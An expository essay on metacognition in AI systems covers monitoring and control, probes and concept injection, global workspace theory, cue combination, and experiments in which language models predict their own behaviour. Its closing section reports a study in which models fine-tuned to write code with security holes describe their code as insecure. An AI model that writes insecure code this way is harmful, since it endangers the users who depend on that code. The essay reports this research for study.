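# Metacognition in AI systems: whether self-knowledge could coordinate perception, planning and action

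## What metacognition is and what counts as self-knowledge in a language model

Metacognition is monitoring one's own cognitive processes and using what one finds to regulate them. For example, someone who notices that they can't remember a name and looks it up has done both. Psychologists began to study metacognition in human memory in the 1960s and later looked for it in children and animals. Since about 2023, researchers have also increasingly used the term in work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models produce statements about how likely their answers are to be right, how they would respond to a given request, and what is happening inside them as they write.

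It is an open question whether a language model's statements about itself draw on its internal state, since it could produce the same words from what it has learned about language models in general. If a model does have information about its internal state, it is also unclear whether that information affects what the model does next, and so whether it could help coordinate perception, planning and action.

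### Flavell's definition and the Nelson-Narens loop

The developmental psychologist John Flavell introduced the term "metacognition" in the 1970s, by analogy with "metalanguage", a language for talking about a language. In a 1979 article, he defined it broadly as knowledge of and thinking about cognitive phenomena, and distinguished metacognitive knowledge from metacognitive experiences. Metacognitive knowledge consists of fairly stable beliefs, such as that one is worse at names than at faces, or that a long list takes more than one reading. A metacognitive experience is an episode, such as suddenly feeling that one has lost track of an argument while reading. A language model could in principle have plenty of metacognitive knowledge, since people have written a great deal about language models, without having anything that corresponds to a metacognitive experience.

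Flavell's definition leaves open how the parts of metacognition connect. In *Metamemory*, the psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990) supplied a mechanism that much of the work on AI borrows. They split cognition into an object level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object level. In monitoring, information from the object level updates the meta-level's model. In control, the meta-level starts, continues or stops an action at the object level. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring and control to listening and speaking on a telephone handset. The relationship is asymmetric because the object level has no model of the meta-level. Two department chairmen who discuss their departments also exchange information, but neither is "meta" to the other.

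Nelson and Narens's running example is a student preparing for an exam. Before she opens the book, she decides how well she needs to know the material to recall it on Friday, a standard they call the norm of study. She then reads a chapter, which is object-level work. In the monitoring step, she shuts the book, tries to list the five causes of a war, gets two, and senses that she has not learned the chapter. Her judgement falls short of her standard, so she exercises control by rereading, perhaps more slowly or with a pencil. She tests herself again and stops once her judgement reaches the standard.

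The loop runs whether or not her judgement is accurate. If she tests herself seconds after reading, the words may still be in short-term memory, and she will stop too early. Nelson and Narens therefore treat introspection as an instrument, like a telescope, whose distortions can be studied, and they note that a system can use even a distorted reading of itself to change its behaviour. How accurately a system monitors itself is a separate question from whether the monitoring affects what it does.

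### What happens inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. In the notation of van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook,

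$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is whatever that layer computes. The numbers that arise between input and output are the model's activations, and "internal state" in this literature nearly always means activations. After the last layer the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next. A model's own words thus come back to it as input, which gives it two possible sources of information about what it has been doing: its activations and its transcript.

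Activations change with every input, while the weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, change only in training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. They then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to change how it behaves. Fine-tuning can teach a model true sentences about itself, which it can then produce without inspecting anything at that moment.

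Researchers use probes, which are small classifiers, to find out what information a model's activations carry. They record the activations while the model reads many inputs with and without a certain property, then train the probe to tell the two groups apart from the activations alone. If the probe also works on new inputs, the activations encode the property. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a powerful enough probe may learn to do the task on its own instead of reading the answer from the activations, and that a property a probe can decode may have no effect on the model's output.

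Researchers can remedy the second problem by intervening on the model's activations. Suppose a researcher runs a model on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, saves the activations at one layer, and pastes them into a run on a sentence about the Colosseum. If the model now places the building in Paris, something in those activations affects the answer. Researchers can also add the activation pattern for a concept to a running model. This is called concept injection when the aim is to see whether the model notices and names the concept. Claims about a model's self-knowledge can therefore rest on its behaviour alone, on what a probe finds, or on what an intervention changes, and van Duijn and colleagues regard the last as the strongest support.

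### Three kinds of self-knowledge

Researchers use both "metacognition" and "self-knowledge" loosely. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), notes that papers on language models often use "metacognition" to mean simply reflecting on an output and then revising it, which matches the psychological concept only roughly. "Self-knowledge" can refer to several abilities. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) lists estimating one's own knowledge and predicting one's own behaviour as separate abilities, and studies another, reporting on internal states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) makes similar distinctions.

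An example shows why they need to be separated. Someone asks a model for the capital of Kazakhstan. The correct answer is Astana, but a model could easily get it wrong, because the city was officially called Nur-Sultan from 2019 to 2022 and the capital was Almaty until 1997. An experimenter can then ask the model about itself in three ways.

| Ability | What the experimenter asks | What settles whether the reply is good |
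|---|---|---|
| Self-prediction | In a fresh conversation, which letter the model's answer would begin with | The answer the model gives when someone does ask |
| Estimating correctness | How likely the answer is to be right | How often answers with that rating turn out right |
| Detecting an internal state | Whether any idea unrelated to the question is active in its processing | The activations at that moment |

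Suppose the model predicts that its answer will begin with N, answers "Nur-Sultan", rates the answer 95 per cent likely to be right, and reports nothing unusual while the experimenter is injecting the concept of the ocean. The model predicts its own answer correctly, but its confidence is badly misplaced and it fails to notice the injection.

Suppose the model instead predicts an A, still answers "Nur-Sultan", and gives that answer a 30 per cent chance of being correct. It has mispredicted its own behaviour, but the low rating suits a wrong answer, although one rating proves little and a fair test would need many questions. If it again fails to name the ocean, only its estimate of correctness has gone well. Alternatively, the model might name the ocean at once but predict the wrong letter and remain quite sure of the out-of-date name.

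These combinations are possible because the replies are about different facts, and a model could reach them by different routes. It might predict its own answer fairly well from patterns in how chatbots usually handle geography, and give a low rating based on the fact that renamed capitals often confuse people. The text offers no clue about the ocean, so if the model reports it correctly and specifically more often than chance, those reports must depend on the activations in some way. Each of the three replies needs a separate test for privileged access, which means information about the model that an outside observer could not get as reliably.

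### First-order and second-order representations

Even a report that depends on the activations may fall short of full self-monitoring, which is usually taken to require representations of the system's own representations. Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025), in *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, call a representation first-order when it concerns the world or the task, such as an object in view, a goal or a remembered fact. A second-order representation (they say "higher-order") concerns another representation in the same system. It might encode how noisy that representation is, or whether it came from the senses or from imagination. "Higher-order" here doesn't mean more sophisticated, and Peters and Azimi Asrari distinguish these representations from "higher cognition" such as task switching.

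In the Kazakhstan case, "this country has renamed its capital more than once" is first-order, and "my memory of the name is weak" is second-order. Either could lower the stated confidence to 30 per cent, and nobody could tell from the number which one did.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that one state can vary with another without being *about* it. A language model does everything by computing over activations, so a model that labels a film review as positive is also reading its own activations, and no one calls that introspection. They compare introspection to reflection, a feature of some programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. They also describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size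 of an activation vector passes a threshold. Such a rule could detect tampering reliably without monitoring anything as its own state.

Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness tries to exclude easy successes of this sort by setting four conditions. First, the report must be accurate. Second, it must be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state changed. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because training taught it the phrase is accurate but not grounded. Third, the state must influence the report internally, so a model that works out its state by rereading its own transcript does not qualify. Fourth, the model must internally represent that it is in the state, and the report must come from that representation. Lindsey illustrates this with a model that is asked what it is thinking about while someone stimulates the neurons that push it towards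 the word "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes it finish with "love". The sentence is true, but it fails the fourth condition because the model had not represented that it was thinking about love before it produced the word.

To get around this, Lindsey asks whether the model notices an unexpected thought. A push towards "love" does not by itself produce a "yes", so the model has to take some further step. This rules out the slip of the tongue but not the threshold rule, which would also produce a "yes". Lindsey says that the experiments offer only indirect evidence on this last condition.

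How much this matters depends on what one wants the word "metacognition" for. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), counts metacognition among ten cognitive faculties and defines all ten by what a system can accomplish, whatever the mechanism. Singh and colleagues use a stronger notion, a dedicated capacity to inspect one's own states. They acknowledge that some philosophers think even people lack this capacity. On those accounts, we learn our own minds by the same inference we use on others, or we answer "do I believe it will rain?" by considering whether it will rain. The same experiment could therefore demonstrate metacognition under the first definition but not the second. The disagreement is partly verbal, but it also matters in practice, because a threshold on the size of a vector catches one sort of disturbance and would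 miss a fault that doesn't change the size.

### Why monitoring without control is only half

If the student senses that she has not learned the chapter but goes to bed anyway, her monitoring is accurate, but she will do no better on Friday than a classmate who never noticed the problem. Nelson and Narens diagram such a case. They call the mechanism "spylike" and compare it to a time traveller who may watch history but not change it.

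Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, applies the distinction between monitoring and control to language models. A model might give its answer "Nur-Sultan" a 30 per cent chance of being correct and then state it without qualification, which is monitoring without control. Another might add "please verify this" to every answer, right or wrong, which controls its output without any monitoring. A model connects the two only if it looks up the answers it rates low and gives the others directly.

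Recent definitions differ on how closely monitoring must be tied to control. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) defines monitoring as the capacity to represent cognitive states "for the purpose of control". *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (2026) requires only that the condition a system tracks be available for later evaluation or control, so a confidence signal in the activations could qualify even if the system never used it. Nelson and Narens's original framework handles this more cleanly by treating monitoring and control as logically independent. A well-calibrated confidence rating can then be real monitoring, even though it is only half of the loop between monitoring and control.

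*Metacognitive Skill Learning* also defines "metacognitive control" narrowly, as regulation that pursues metacognitive goals as ends in themselves. Nelson and Narens do not impose this condition. The narrow definition would seem to exclude a student who rereads to pass a test. It would also exclude nearly every case of interest in AI systems, because they mostly take their goals from users.

Monitoring and control need not happen in the same place either. A user who sees the model's "30 per cent" and checks an atlas has supplied the control. A harness, the ordinary program that calls a model repeatedly and gives it tools, can also supply it by sending every low-rated answer to a search engine. Van Duijn and colleagues argue that a capacity missing from a bare model may appear at the level of the whole system. On that view, the loop belongs to the model and harness together, though the model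 on its own only monitors.

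## How self-knowledge could help coordinate perception, planning and action

Someone whose glasses fog up at the top of a staircase puts a hand on the rail, relies more on her feet than her eyes, and goes down slowly or waits for the lenses to clear. She changes how she perceives, plans and moves because one source of information has got worse. Coordination here means using information about a system's own state to adjust how its perception, planning and action work together. This goes further than the student's loop of testing herself and rereading, which regulates a single activity.

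People clearly manage this, but they may not need self-knowledge to do it. The woman on the stairs may represent her eyesight as currently unreliable, and several processes may use that representation. Alternatively, a blurred image may just produce weaker signals, which then have less influence without anything in her brain tracking how well she sees. Shea and Frith (2019) make a detailed case for the first account in *The Global Workspace Needs Metacognition*.

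### The global workspace

Shea and Frith start from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars developed in the 1980s. On this theory, the brain is largely a collection of specialised processors for tasks such as recognising faces, parsing sentences and keeping the body upright. They work fast, in parallel and unconsciously, and each has little access to what the others compute. The workspace is a shared store that holds very little at a time, but every processor can read its contents. Baars, Geld and Kozma (2021), in *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, trace the idea to early AI, where a "global workspace" was a short-lived memory that let many specialised programs work together on one problem.

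*What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (Dehaene, Lau and Kouider, 2017) uses a car to show what a system without a workspace lacks. When the fuel light comes on, the engine keeps burning fuel at the same rate and the car drives past petrol stations marked on its own GPS map, because the other modules never receive the information that fuel is low. A thirsty elephant, by contrast, may walk 50 kilometres to a water hole. To do this, it has to combine information from its senses and memory, settle on one destination, and keep to it while coordinating its other actions with that goal.

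Most workspace theorists offer their theory as an explanation of consciousness. Coordination depends on where information goes and what it changes, so it makes little difference here whether the theory explains consciousness.

### From input to action

Shea and Frith use the example of deciding when and how to shake someone's hand. They divide this process into inputs, transitions within the workspace, and outputs.

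Two specialised systems supply the inputs. One controls reaching and grasping, and the other handles social cognition, including what the other person probably expects. Internally, each may consider many possibilities and their probabilities. That is far too much to share, so each sends the workspace a heavily compressed result. The reaching system sends an estimate of how easy a handshake would be, and the social system sends a judgement about whether this person would expect one.

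Compressing a result into a single estimate discards the range of possibilities, so a process that reads the estimate can't tell how certain it was. For example, the social system would send the same message, "She expects a handshake", whether it found nothing to suggest otherwise or was almost guessing. Shea and Frith therefore propose that each estimate enters the workspace together with a level of confidence in it.

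The transitions come next, as processes in the workspace compare the two pairs and draw a conclusion. If the reach looks easy and certain but the social verdict is barely better than a guess, it makes sense to wait half a second and see whether the other person's arm moves. If the social verdict is firm but the reach is doubtful because a wide table is in between, it makes sense to step round the table. The best estimates ("easy enough", "expected") are the same in both cases, but the difference in confidences calls for different actions and for a closer look at different things.

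The conclusion, with its own level of confidence, goes back to the specialised systems, and the reaching system turns it into a movement. The person may also explain the decision if someone asks, and Shea and Frith note that social norms will affect how much confidence she admits to.

This only works if the confidences are comparable. The reaching system works in centimetres, which the social system doesn't use. Shea and Frith suggest that the brain could use something like a statistician's standard score, $(x-\mu)/\sigma$, which expresses a value as a distance from the average in units of the usual spread. Two people who share their confidence in a common form can make nearly the best decision that their combined information allows. Shea and Frith's central argument applies the same reasoning to processes within one person.

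Confidence can settle disputes about a single fact, and it can also guide a choice between thoughts that concern different things and can't be averaged. In another of their examples, a shopper sees a chocolate bar and thinks of buying it for a nephew who likes them. The nephew is allergic to nuts. The shopper isn't sure the bar is free of nuts but is very sure they would regret an allergic reaction, so they leave it on the shelf. The decision depends on how sure the shopper is of each thought.

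Shea and Frith conclude that representations in the workspace *always* have a metacognitive component. Their functional argument supports a weaker claim, that a workspace would do its job better if they did. They accept that a system could reason and decide without tracking how reliable its representations are, though its decisions would be less than optimal. They reach the stronger conclusion by adding an empirical argument. The brain already weights information by reliability within vision, between the senses and in controlling movement, so it probably does so in the workspace too. This inference is reasonable for brains, but it carries over less easily to an AI system, which may have been trained on tasks where approximate weighting was good enough.

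### Weighing two estimates

The model for this coordination is cue combination, in which people merge what they see with what they feel. Suppose vision gives an estimate $\hat{s}_V$ of an object's width, with standard deviation $\sigma_V$, and touch gives an estimate $\hat{s}_T$, with standard deviation $\sigma_T$. The standard deviation measures how much a source's estimates vary from one occasion to the next. *Cue Combination Within a Bayesian Framework* (Alais and Burr, 2019) describes the best way to combine the estimates as a weighted sum, with each weight inversely proportional to the estimate's variance, the square of its standard deviation.

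$$\hat{s} = w_V\,\hat{s}_V + w_T\,\hat{s}_T, \qquad w_V = \frac{1/\sigma_V^2}{1/\sigma_V^2 + 1/\sigma_T^2}, \qquad w_T = 1 - w_V$$

Suppose vision puts the object at 10 cm with a standard deviation of 1, and touch puts it at 13 cm with a standard deviation of 2. The inverse variances are 1 and 0.25, so vision gets a weight of 1/1.25 = 0.8 and touch gets 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 13 = 10.6 cm. Its variance is

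$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma_V^2\,\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_T^2} = \frac{1 \times 4}{1 + 4} = 0.8$$

which is a standard deviation of about 0.89 cm, better than either source alone.

If the system swaps the two reliabilities, the same formula gives 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 13 = 12.4 cm. The estimates from the eye and the hand haven't changed, so the shift of nearly 2 cm comes entirely from the system's mistake about its own reliabilities.

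| How the system weights the two sources | Weight on vision | Estimate | Actual standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| By their true reliability | 0.8 | 10.6 cm | 0.89 cm |
| Vision only | 1.0 | 10.0 cm | 1.00 cm |
| Equally | 0.5 | 11.5 cm | 1.12 cm |
| By swapped reliabilities | 0.2 | 12.4 cm | 1.61 cm |

A system with no information about its own reliability could weight the sources equally and would do clearly better than one that was confidently wrong. The swap also makes the system underestimate its error without being able to detect this. The formula for the combined variance is symmetrical, so after the swap it still yields 0.89 cm when the true figure is 1.61 cm. A system that used the lower figure to plan a hand's grip would allow too little margin for error.

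If the system misjudges the standard deviations of both sources by the same factor, the weights do not change. Suppose it takes them to be 0.5 and 1 cm, half their true values. The weights are still 0.8 and 0.2, and the estimate is still 10.6 cm. But the system now computes a combined standard deviation of 0.45 cm, which is also half what it should be, so it may skip a second look that it needed. Merging estimates requires only the *relative* reliability of the sources, whereas deciding whether to act or check requires their absolute reliability. A system could therefore combine its sources well but still fail to recognize when it needs to check.

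The formula assumes that both estimates are right on average and that their errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Where those assumptions roughly hold, people come close to it. In an experiment by Ernst and Banks, summarised in *The effect of active hand movement on visually perceived depth direction*, participants judged an object's width by sight and touch while the experimenters added noise to the visual display. As the noise increased, touch came to dominate their judgments. Allen and Goldreich (2026), in *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, found that people also combine cues optimally within touch. Their participants held a disk between finger and thumb and judged its size, which both the gap between the fingers and the dent in the skin help indicate.

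The weights have to change from moment to moment, since the reliability of sight depends on factors such as the object's size and the angle of view. *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* says that the brain "knows" how much to rely on each sense. The quotation marks are appropriate, because the experiments establish that the weights follow reliability but not that anything in the brain represents reliability as such.

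### Global availability and self-monitoring

Shea and Frith argued against a well-known view that sharing information and monitoring oneself are separate achievements. Dehaene and colleagues label them C1 and C2 and call them "orthogonal", meaning a system can have either without the other. In C1, or global availability, the system selects a piece of information, which its processes can then recall, act on and report. In C2, or self-monitoring, the system obtains information about its own processing, such as whether it knows something or has just made an error.

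Self-monitoring and global availability can each occur without the other. Skilled typists slow down after a typing error even when they haven't consciously noticed it, so they are monitoring themselves without the error being globally available. A false memory is globally available, because the person can describe it and act on it, but they have no accurate sense of how far to trust it.

The second example isn't decisive against Shea and Frith. Someone with a false memory usually does feel confident, but the confidence is wrong, like the swapped reliabilities above. Shea and Frith reasonably reply that poor accuracy doesn't show that a representation lacks a confidence. Part of the disagreement is about how accurate the evaluation must be, since Dehaene and colleagues require an accurate one before they count a case as C2, while Shea and Frith count any rating. The two accounts also agree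 that the workspace loses information. Dehaene and colleagues hold that it reduces a stream of probabilities to a single sample and that people become overconfident as a result. Shea and Frith want a confidence attached to representations because of the same loss.

Even if C1 and C2 are separable, Dehaene and colleagues think they work best together, with self-knowledge helping to assign tasks as well as weigh estimates. If the car had a workspace, "fuel low" would reach every module, but something would still have to determine which module should deal with it. For that the car would need a record of its own capacities: where it is, how much fuel it burns, and the fact that it has a map that can locate petrol stations. Dehaene and colleagues describe a machine that keeps a list of its subprograms, estimates each one's chance of succeeding at various tasks, and updates the estimates when a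 part fails. Children do something similar in mental arithmetic when they choose between counting, adding and recalling an answer according to what they are good at.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026) go further in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on a workspace-like structure that Anthropic researchers reported inside one of the company's models. They write that, to route information flexibly, a system *must* maintain a model of its own capacity. This seems too strong. A fixed rule that sends every low-fuel signal to the GPS would get the car to a petrol station without a self-model. The rule fails when the GPS loses its signal, whereas a car that had lowered its estimate of the GPS's reliability could use its camera to look for road signs. Training could also supply a rule for that case and many others. A self-model therefore matters most when the system's abilities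 change or when it meets a task for which it has no ready-made route.

Carter and six other researchers objected to C1 and C2 on other grounds, arguing in a letter to *Science* that neither is necessary or sufficient for subjective experience. Dehaene and colleagues replied that this begged the question, since experience may consist of nothing more than C1 and C2 processing. Because the dispute is about subjective experience, it does not affect the argument about routing.

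### Can training build in good weighting?

The most serious objection to the functional argument is that weighting by reliability is useful but doesn't require self-monitoring. Shea and Frith themselves allow for this objection, because they don't regard every representation of probability as metacognitive. When cells in the visual system encode the probability that some dots are drifting in each possible direction, those probabilities are first-order because they are about the dots, whereas confidence in that representation would be second-order.

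*Bayesian inference with probabilistic population codes* (Ma, Beck and colleagues, 2006) showed how first-order signals could weight sources by their reliability. Nerve cells respond variably, and for a certain kind of variability, the best way to combine two sources is to add up their activity. In a simplified version of the width example, each cell has a preferred width and fires most when the object is close to it, and a more reliable source makes its cells fire more. If vision produces 80 spikes, whose preferred widths average 10 cm, and touch produces 20 spikes that average 13 cm, the average across all 100 spikes is 10.6 cm. Pooling the spikes gives vision a weight of 0.8 and touch a weight of 0.2, though no process calculated a weight or looked up how reliable vision was. *Conductance-based dendrites perform Bayes-optimal cue integration* places a related mechanism within single neurons.

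Researchers had designed many earlier networks of this kind by hand. Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, asked whether ordinary training would produce the same ability. They trained standard networks on nine tasks from perception research, giving only the right answers as feedback and no information about probabilities. The networks came close to optimal performance. In one test, Orhan and Ma trained a network on just 50 examples in which its two sources were equally reliable, either both poor or both good. When they made one source's signal up to five times as strong as the other's, the network shifted its weighting of the two sources in the right direction, with an error about 11 per cent above the best possible.

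They also tested whether the network's internal layer preserved information about uncertainty. They froze the layer, connected it to a new network with a third source, and trained the rest. To weigh the first two sources against the third, the new network needed information about how uncertain the first two were, which it could get only through the frozen layer. It performed almost optimally, so the layer must have preserved most of this information, although nobody had trained it to.

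This result counts against the idea that good weighting needs a separate monitoring system, but it also shows that a network trained only to answer correctly can end up with information about its own uncertainty that another process can use. However, the second network had to learn to read that particular layer. In Shea and Frith's picture, confidence comes in a format that any process can read without first learning how, even if it has never dealt with that source before. They stress that the workspace brings together representations that the person has never experienced together. An attached confidence should be most valuable for these new combinations, because training has had no chance to build in the right weights.

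Evidence from current AI systems mostly fits the first-order account. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four models that take both text and images a set of 2,765 questions where the two disagreed. A passage might describe a grey sky, for instance, while the picture showed a blue one. They blurred the images and scrambled words in the passages to varying degrees, and measured how strongly each model preferred one answer. They then tried to predict that preference from how the model responded to each source alone:

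$$\text{preference} = \pi_0 + \beta_T\, e_T + \beta_V\, e_V$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model's leaning with neither source present, $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the shifts produced by the text and the image, and the two $\beta$s are fixed weights. All but the weights are in log-odds, where positive numbers favour the text's answer and negative numbers favour the image's. With no prior leaning and both weights at 1, text evidence of +2 and image evidence of −3 add up to −1, which is a 73 per cent preference for "blue". If blurring the image weakens its evidence to −1, the total becomes +1, a 73 per cent preference for "grey". The blurred image loses influence because it provides weaker evidence, and the model needs no separate estimate of image quality.

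Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on cases with at most one degraded source and tested the rule where both were degraded. It explained 80 to 86 per cent of the variation in three of the models and 69 per cent in the fourth. A rule of following the more confident source did much worse. The fitted weights worked almost as well on new kinds of damage, such as blacked-out patches. But they often favoured one source. Two of the models gave text only about 0.6 times the weight they gave images on every dataset. Such a constant bias looks more like something learned in training than the result of checking each source, although a behavioural study can't rule out that the models also represent reliability internally.

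Built-in weighting can also fail. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) gave nine models text, a picture or both, and asked them to estimate quantities such as the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path. In a line-length task, many of the models relied less on the image when the experimenters blurred it. But on the path task, GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect from text alone and much worse from pictures, yet when it had both, it gave the picture enough weight to make its answers less accurate. This error is a milder form of the swapped reliabilities. If the model had accurately estimated its own skill with each format and used that estimate, it would have almost ignored the picture. The experiment can't show whether the model lacked such an estimate or had one that didn't affect its answer.

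### Does every item in the workspace carry a confidence?

Workspace theorists object to Shea and Frith that workspace theory has always included metacognition. Baars and colleagues point out that Baars described two kinds in 1988. One is conscious, as when a writer thinks about her own thoughts while editing a text. The other is unconscious, with specialised processors that monitor what passes through the workspace and interrupt if they detect a serious problem. They give the example of someone who looks at a bush in bright sun and consciously sees branches and shadows, while an unconscious circuit detects a snake.

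This offers a different design, in which items carry no confidence and separate critics monitor the workspace. It could also support coordination, since a critic that halts a bad plan is both monitoring and controlling. The snake detector is an awkward example of metacognition because it makes a second judgment about the bush, which is first-order. A critic that detected that the view of the bush was too poor to rely on would be a better example. And a critic that can only interrupt can't decide how much each of several conflicting items should count, which is what Shea and Frith wanted confidence for.

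Baars and colleagues also mention states of deep absorption, in which people have vivid experiences but afterwards remember hardly any judgements about them. This counts against "always" only if the missing judgements are the same thing as the attached confidence. Shea and Frith distinguish confidence that accompanies a representation from a judgement made when asked. As evidence that the first kind is automatic, they cite an electrical signal over the front of the scalp about a tenth of a second after a wrong response. The signal appears even when nobody has asked for a confidence rating, and it is larger when the person is less sure of what she perceived.

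They also cite experiments on mental load in which keeping a few items in mind didn't harm people's ability to judge their own accuracy on a perceptual task, but having to rearrange those items did. This would be expected if confidence and the manipulation of ideas share the workspace. However, the result is still a correlation between two kinds of performance, and mental load disrupts many things.

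Shea and Frith propose a more direct test. Researchers can train people to produce a chosen pattern of brain activity by giving them feedback from a scanner. A participant could learn to produce the pattern that goes with low confidence, and then do so just before the second of two stimuli that she has to compare. If the confidence attached to a stimulus determines its weight, the second stimulus should count for less in her decision, even though the stimulus itself hasn't changed. If her decision stays the same, something else must determine the weight, perhaps the strength of the first-order signal.

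## Experiments in which language models predict their own behaviour

A system can plan around its weaknesses only if it has some idea of how it will behave. For a language model, this is the easiest kind of self-knowledge to check, because an experimenter can compare the model's prediction with its actual answer. Most work on self-prediction builds on the experiments in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024).

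### How Binder and colleagues tested for introspection

In a typical question, the model must suppose that someone asked it to continue the sequence "sheep, lion, cow", then say what the second character of its answer would be, without writing out any reasoning. Binder and colleagues asked for a property of the answer because a model asked for the whole answer could ignore the word "suppose" and just continue the sequence. Other properties included the first word, whether a number would be odd or even, and whether the model would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options.

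"Looking Inward" (Binder et al., 2024) defines a model as introspecting on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data, does not. "I am GPT-4o" probably fails this test, because the training data or the prompt is likely to contain it. "I am bad at three-digit multiplication" fails if the training data included many corrections of the model's answers, since another model could draw the same conclusion from them. Giving another model all of the first model's training data is impractical, so the experiments instead use a second model trained on thousands of examples of the first model's behaviour.

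### Why accuracy needs two comparisons

Suppose a model continues 100 number sequences and has to predict whether each of its answers will be even. It writes an even number 80 times. Of the 20 odd answers, 10 come from sequences like "1, 3, 5", where almost any model would write 7. The other 10 come from sequences like "2, 3, 5", which this model continues with 7 (the primes), although 8 (the sum of the previous two numbers) would also fit.

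| Predictor | How it predicts | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule | Always says "even" | 80 |
| A second model | Works out the clear sequences, says "even" for the rest | 90 |
| The model itself | Also gets 6 of the 10 ambiguous sequences right | 96 |

Of the model's 96 points, 80 could be earned by a fixed rule of always predicting the most common answer, and another 10 by arithmetic. At most the last 6 points are evidence of anything particular to this model. A score of 90 would have comfortably beaten the fixed rule without showing any sign of privileged access, and a score of 78 would have fallen below the rule.

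### What the experiments found

Binder and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on roughly 30,000 questions about the models' own behaviour. The training questions came from six sets of prompts and the test questions from six others, but both asked about the same properties of the models' responses. For example, a model trained to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completions might be tested on predicting the second character of an animal's name.

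Before this training, the models did about as well as the fixed rule, and only GPT-4o did slightly better. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. Some of that gain may have little to do with self-knowledge, because the models also learned to answer questions they would have refused. Untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, and each refusal counted as a wrong prediction.

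The comparison with a second model avoids this problem, because both models have had the training. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 48.5 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, managed 31.8 per cent, although it is generally the more capable model. The result also held in reverse, with GPT-4o predicting its own behaviour with 49.4 per cent accuracy and Llama predicting GPT-4o's with 36.6 per cent. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5 was the exception, beating the second model by only 0.8 percentage points.

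The second model read questions addressed to "you" that were about a different model, so its own habits might have interfered with its predictions. Binder and colleagues thought that tens of thousands of examples would overcome this, and early experiments supported that view.

The self-trained models could also predict, to some extent, how likely they were to give their second and third choices. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent. A well-calibrated prediction of the second character would then be "a" 70 per cent of the time and "e" 30 per cent. The training examples recorded only each model's most likely answer, not these proportions. Yet on the second character of animal names, Llama's average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points after training, whereas when GPT-4o was trained on Llama's answers, the error fell only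 to 21.3. For some other properties, such as whether Llama would choose the option that fitted a given ethical stance, the advantage of self-prediction was much less clear.

In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues tested whether a model's predictions about itself would change when its behaviour did. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of them to hypothetical questions. This changed GPT-4o's behaviour, including on prompts outside the new training set. On the prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. A model that had memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting its old behaviour. GPT-4 gave similar results and GPT-3.5 weaker ones. Fine-tuning on larger numbers of Claude's answers,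 though, made the models lose the ability to predict themselves.

### Where self-prediction fails

Binder and colleagues suggest that models predict their own behaviour by self-simulation. Asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", the model may compute "Fuji" in its earlier layers and extract the "u" in later ones. They did not look inside the models to check this, but it would explain many of the failures. Models could not beat the most-common-answer rule when asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. All of these depend on text that a model produces over many steps, and it probably cannot run through them all before giving a one-word prediction.

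The model also lost its advantage over a second model when predicting whether it would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 per cent accuracy, well above the 50 per cent baseline, but GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5 per cent accuracy. The training didn't help much with other kinds of self-knowledge either. On a broad test of what models know about themselves and their circumstances, GPT-4o clearly improved on only one task, predicting its own next tokens, which is nearly what it had trained on. It also got no better at coordinating with copies of itself.

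### Describing tendencies learned in training

It would be more useful for a model to describe its general tendencies than to predict a single answer, which anyone can find by running the model. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples that showed a behaviour without naming it, then asked the models to describe themselves. A model that had learned to choose gambles over safe payments, for instance, described itself as risk-seeking, and one that had learned to write code with security holes described its code as insecure.

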